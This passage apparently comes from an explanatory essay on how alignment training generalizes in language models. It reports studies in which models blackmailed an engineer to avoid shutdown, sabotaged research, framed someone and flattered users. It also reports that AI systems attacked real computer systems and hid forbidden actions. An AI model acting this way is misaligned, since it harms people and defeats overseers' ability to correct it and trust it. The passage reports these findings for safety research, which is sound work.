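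Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 training steps with four examples each, the misalignment had almost disappeared. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well and left 0.5% of answers misaligned. The model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the broad misalignment was easier to undo than the specific habit of writing insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original levels.

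However, restoring a good character is probably easier than creating one. GPT-4o had gone through extensive training before anyone fine-tuned it on insecure code, and most of the effects of that training may have survived the fine-tuning. The researchers say their result does not mean that light fine-tuning can remove every kind of misalignment.

### Training on good reasons

Anthropic has tested whether good conduct spreads to situations unlike the training data. In 2025, its researchers found that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas. In one, an AI working for a company learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models used the affair to blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports what reduced this behaviour.

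The researchers first tried the most obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI resists the temptation. This worked surprisingly badly. They then had Claude answer similar dilemmas with extra instructions, for instance to be open about its uncertainty and to respect rules even when it argues against them, and removed these instructions before training on the answers. The new answers showed the same good behaviour as the first set but contained more ethical reasoning, and training on them helped far more.

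In the most efficient data set, users ask for advice about dilemmas in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and Claude gives a thoughtful answer. None of the examples show an AI facing a dilemma of its own. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are words or pieces of words.

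| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good choices with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, in larger quantity | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on advice to users therefore had the same effect as training on 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas. This result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

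The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated check for misbehaviour that Kutasov and colleagues ran. Training on similar dilemmas lowered the rate of blackmail but didn't improve results on checks further from the training. They consider this risky because it removes the warning sign while leaving most of the problem. Anthropic had used such dilemmas to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

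One possible reason that examples of good choices have much less effect than examples of bad code is that Claude wrote the good choices itself, so they contained little that it would not have produced anyway. Training changes a model most when the model was unlikely to produce the data itself, and an assistant is much less likely to put a security hole in a program for a trusting user. Giving the reasons behind a choice also narrows down the rules that fit it. Refusing to blackmail an engineer is compatible with honesty, fear of getting caught or a rule about engineers, but an explanation of why blackmail is wrong fits honesty best. The control with educational code is consistent with this, since the same code had a different effect when the examples gave a good reason for it.

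Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on both cut the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%, even though many of the stories were about ordinary situations, such as a difficult conversation with a user. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, which could have improved both their memory of the constitution and their behavior, so this doesn't show that knowing the constitution made them behave better.

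Some evidence suggests that the models did not fully learn what they were taught. The trained models, even Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. The tests also cover only a limited set of situations, and the researchers do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

Anthropic's more recent experience is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

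The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that most straightforward training transferred badly. They succeeded after trying many versions of the data and checking each with tests very unlike the data. Good conduct can spread in these models, but developers can't count on it to spread by itself. Evidence from real use should count for more than evidence from a few test scenarios, and it suggests that the best methods so far leave large gaps.

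### Side effects of a single value

Even when a value does spread, other values may spread with it. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 15 values, one value at a time. Most of the values were attractive, such as honesty, empathy and creativity, but they also included deception and violence. For each value, they collected pairs of answers in which only one answer expressed it, and trained the model to prefer that answer, even where the original raters had preferred the other.

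Training on one value made the models express related values more, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on positive values made the models safer when users asked for something harmful, which supports the hope that good traits reinforce one another. But training on each of the 15 values also made the models sound more human, more validating and more sycophantic. A developer who wants an honest model probably wouldn't want it to flatter people.

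Some of these links may come from the data rather than the models. If honest answers in the collection are also warmer than the alternatives, a model will learn warmth even if it represents the two traits separately. The labels were also imperfect, as human annotators agreed that the intended value was present in about 77% of the examples they checked, and in only 38% of those for empathy. Arora and colleagues define values as traits that appear in a model's text, so their results are weak evidence of how the models would act when something is at stake. Still, developers have to train on real text, where traits come mixed together, so they will get such side effects whatever the cause.

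### What a model has read about AI

Reward models inherit some of their leanings from the language models they start from, and an AI assistant's behavior also seems to come partly from its earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4's blackmail came mainly from pretraining. Its safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations without tools. They suggest that when it was put in charge of a company's e-mail, it treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories usually do.

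When researchers changed the AI's name in one of the dilemmas, the model misbehaved considerably more under other names than as Claude, as if its safety training applied mainly to a character called Claude. They also trained a model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them designed to resemble the tests, and misbehaviour fell significantly. They aren't sure which feature of the stories helped, and any stories about kind AIs might work.

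According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues found that what a model learns about AI during pretraining continues to influence its behaviour after later training. Zhang and colleagues themselves found a modest correlation, about 0.3 on average, between how harmless a pretrained model's answers to particular questions were and how harmless the answers were from misaligned models fine-tuned from it. Some of the variation between questions may therefore predate the fine-tuning that caused the misalignment.

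In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models, between pretraining and fine-tuning, on documents that discuss a specification of how the model should behave. Two models trained on documents about different specifications could end up with different values after identical fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples were consistent with more than one set of general values, and the earlier documents determined which set each model learned. Developers can therefore use such documents to influence how a model generalizes from later training, provided they know which values they want it to learn.
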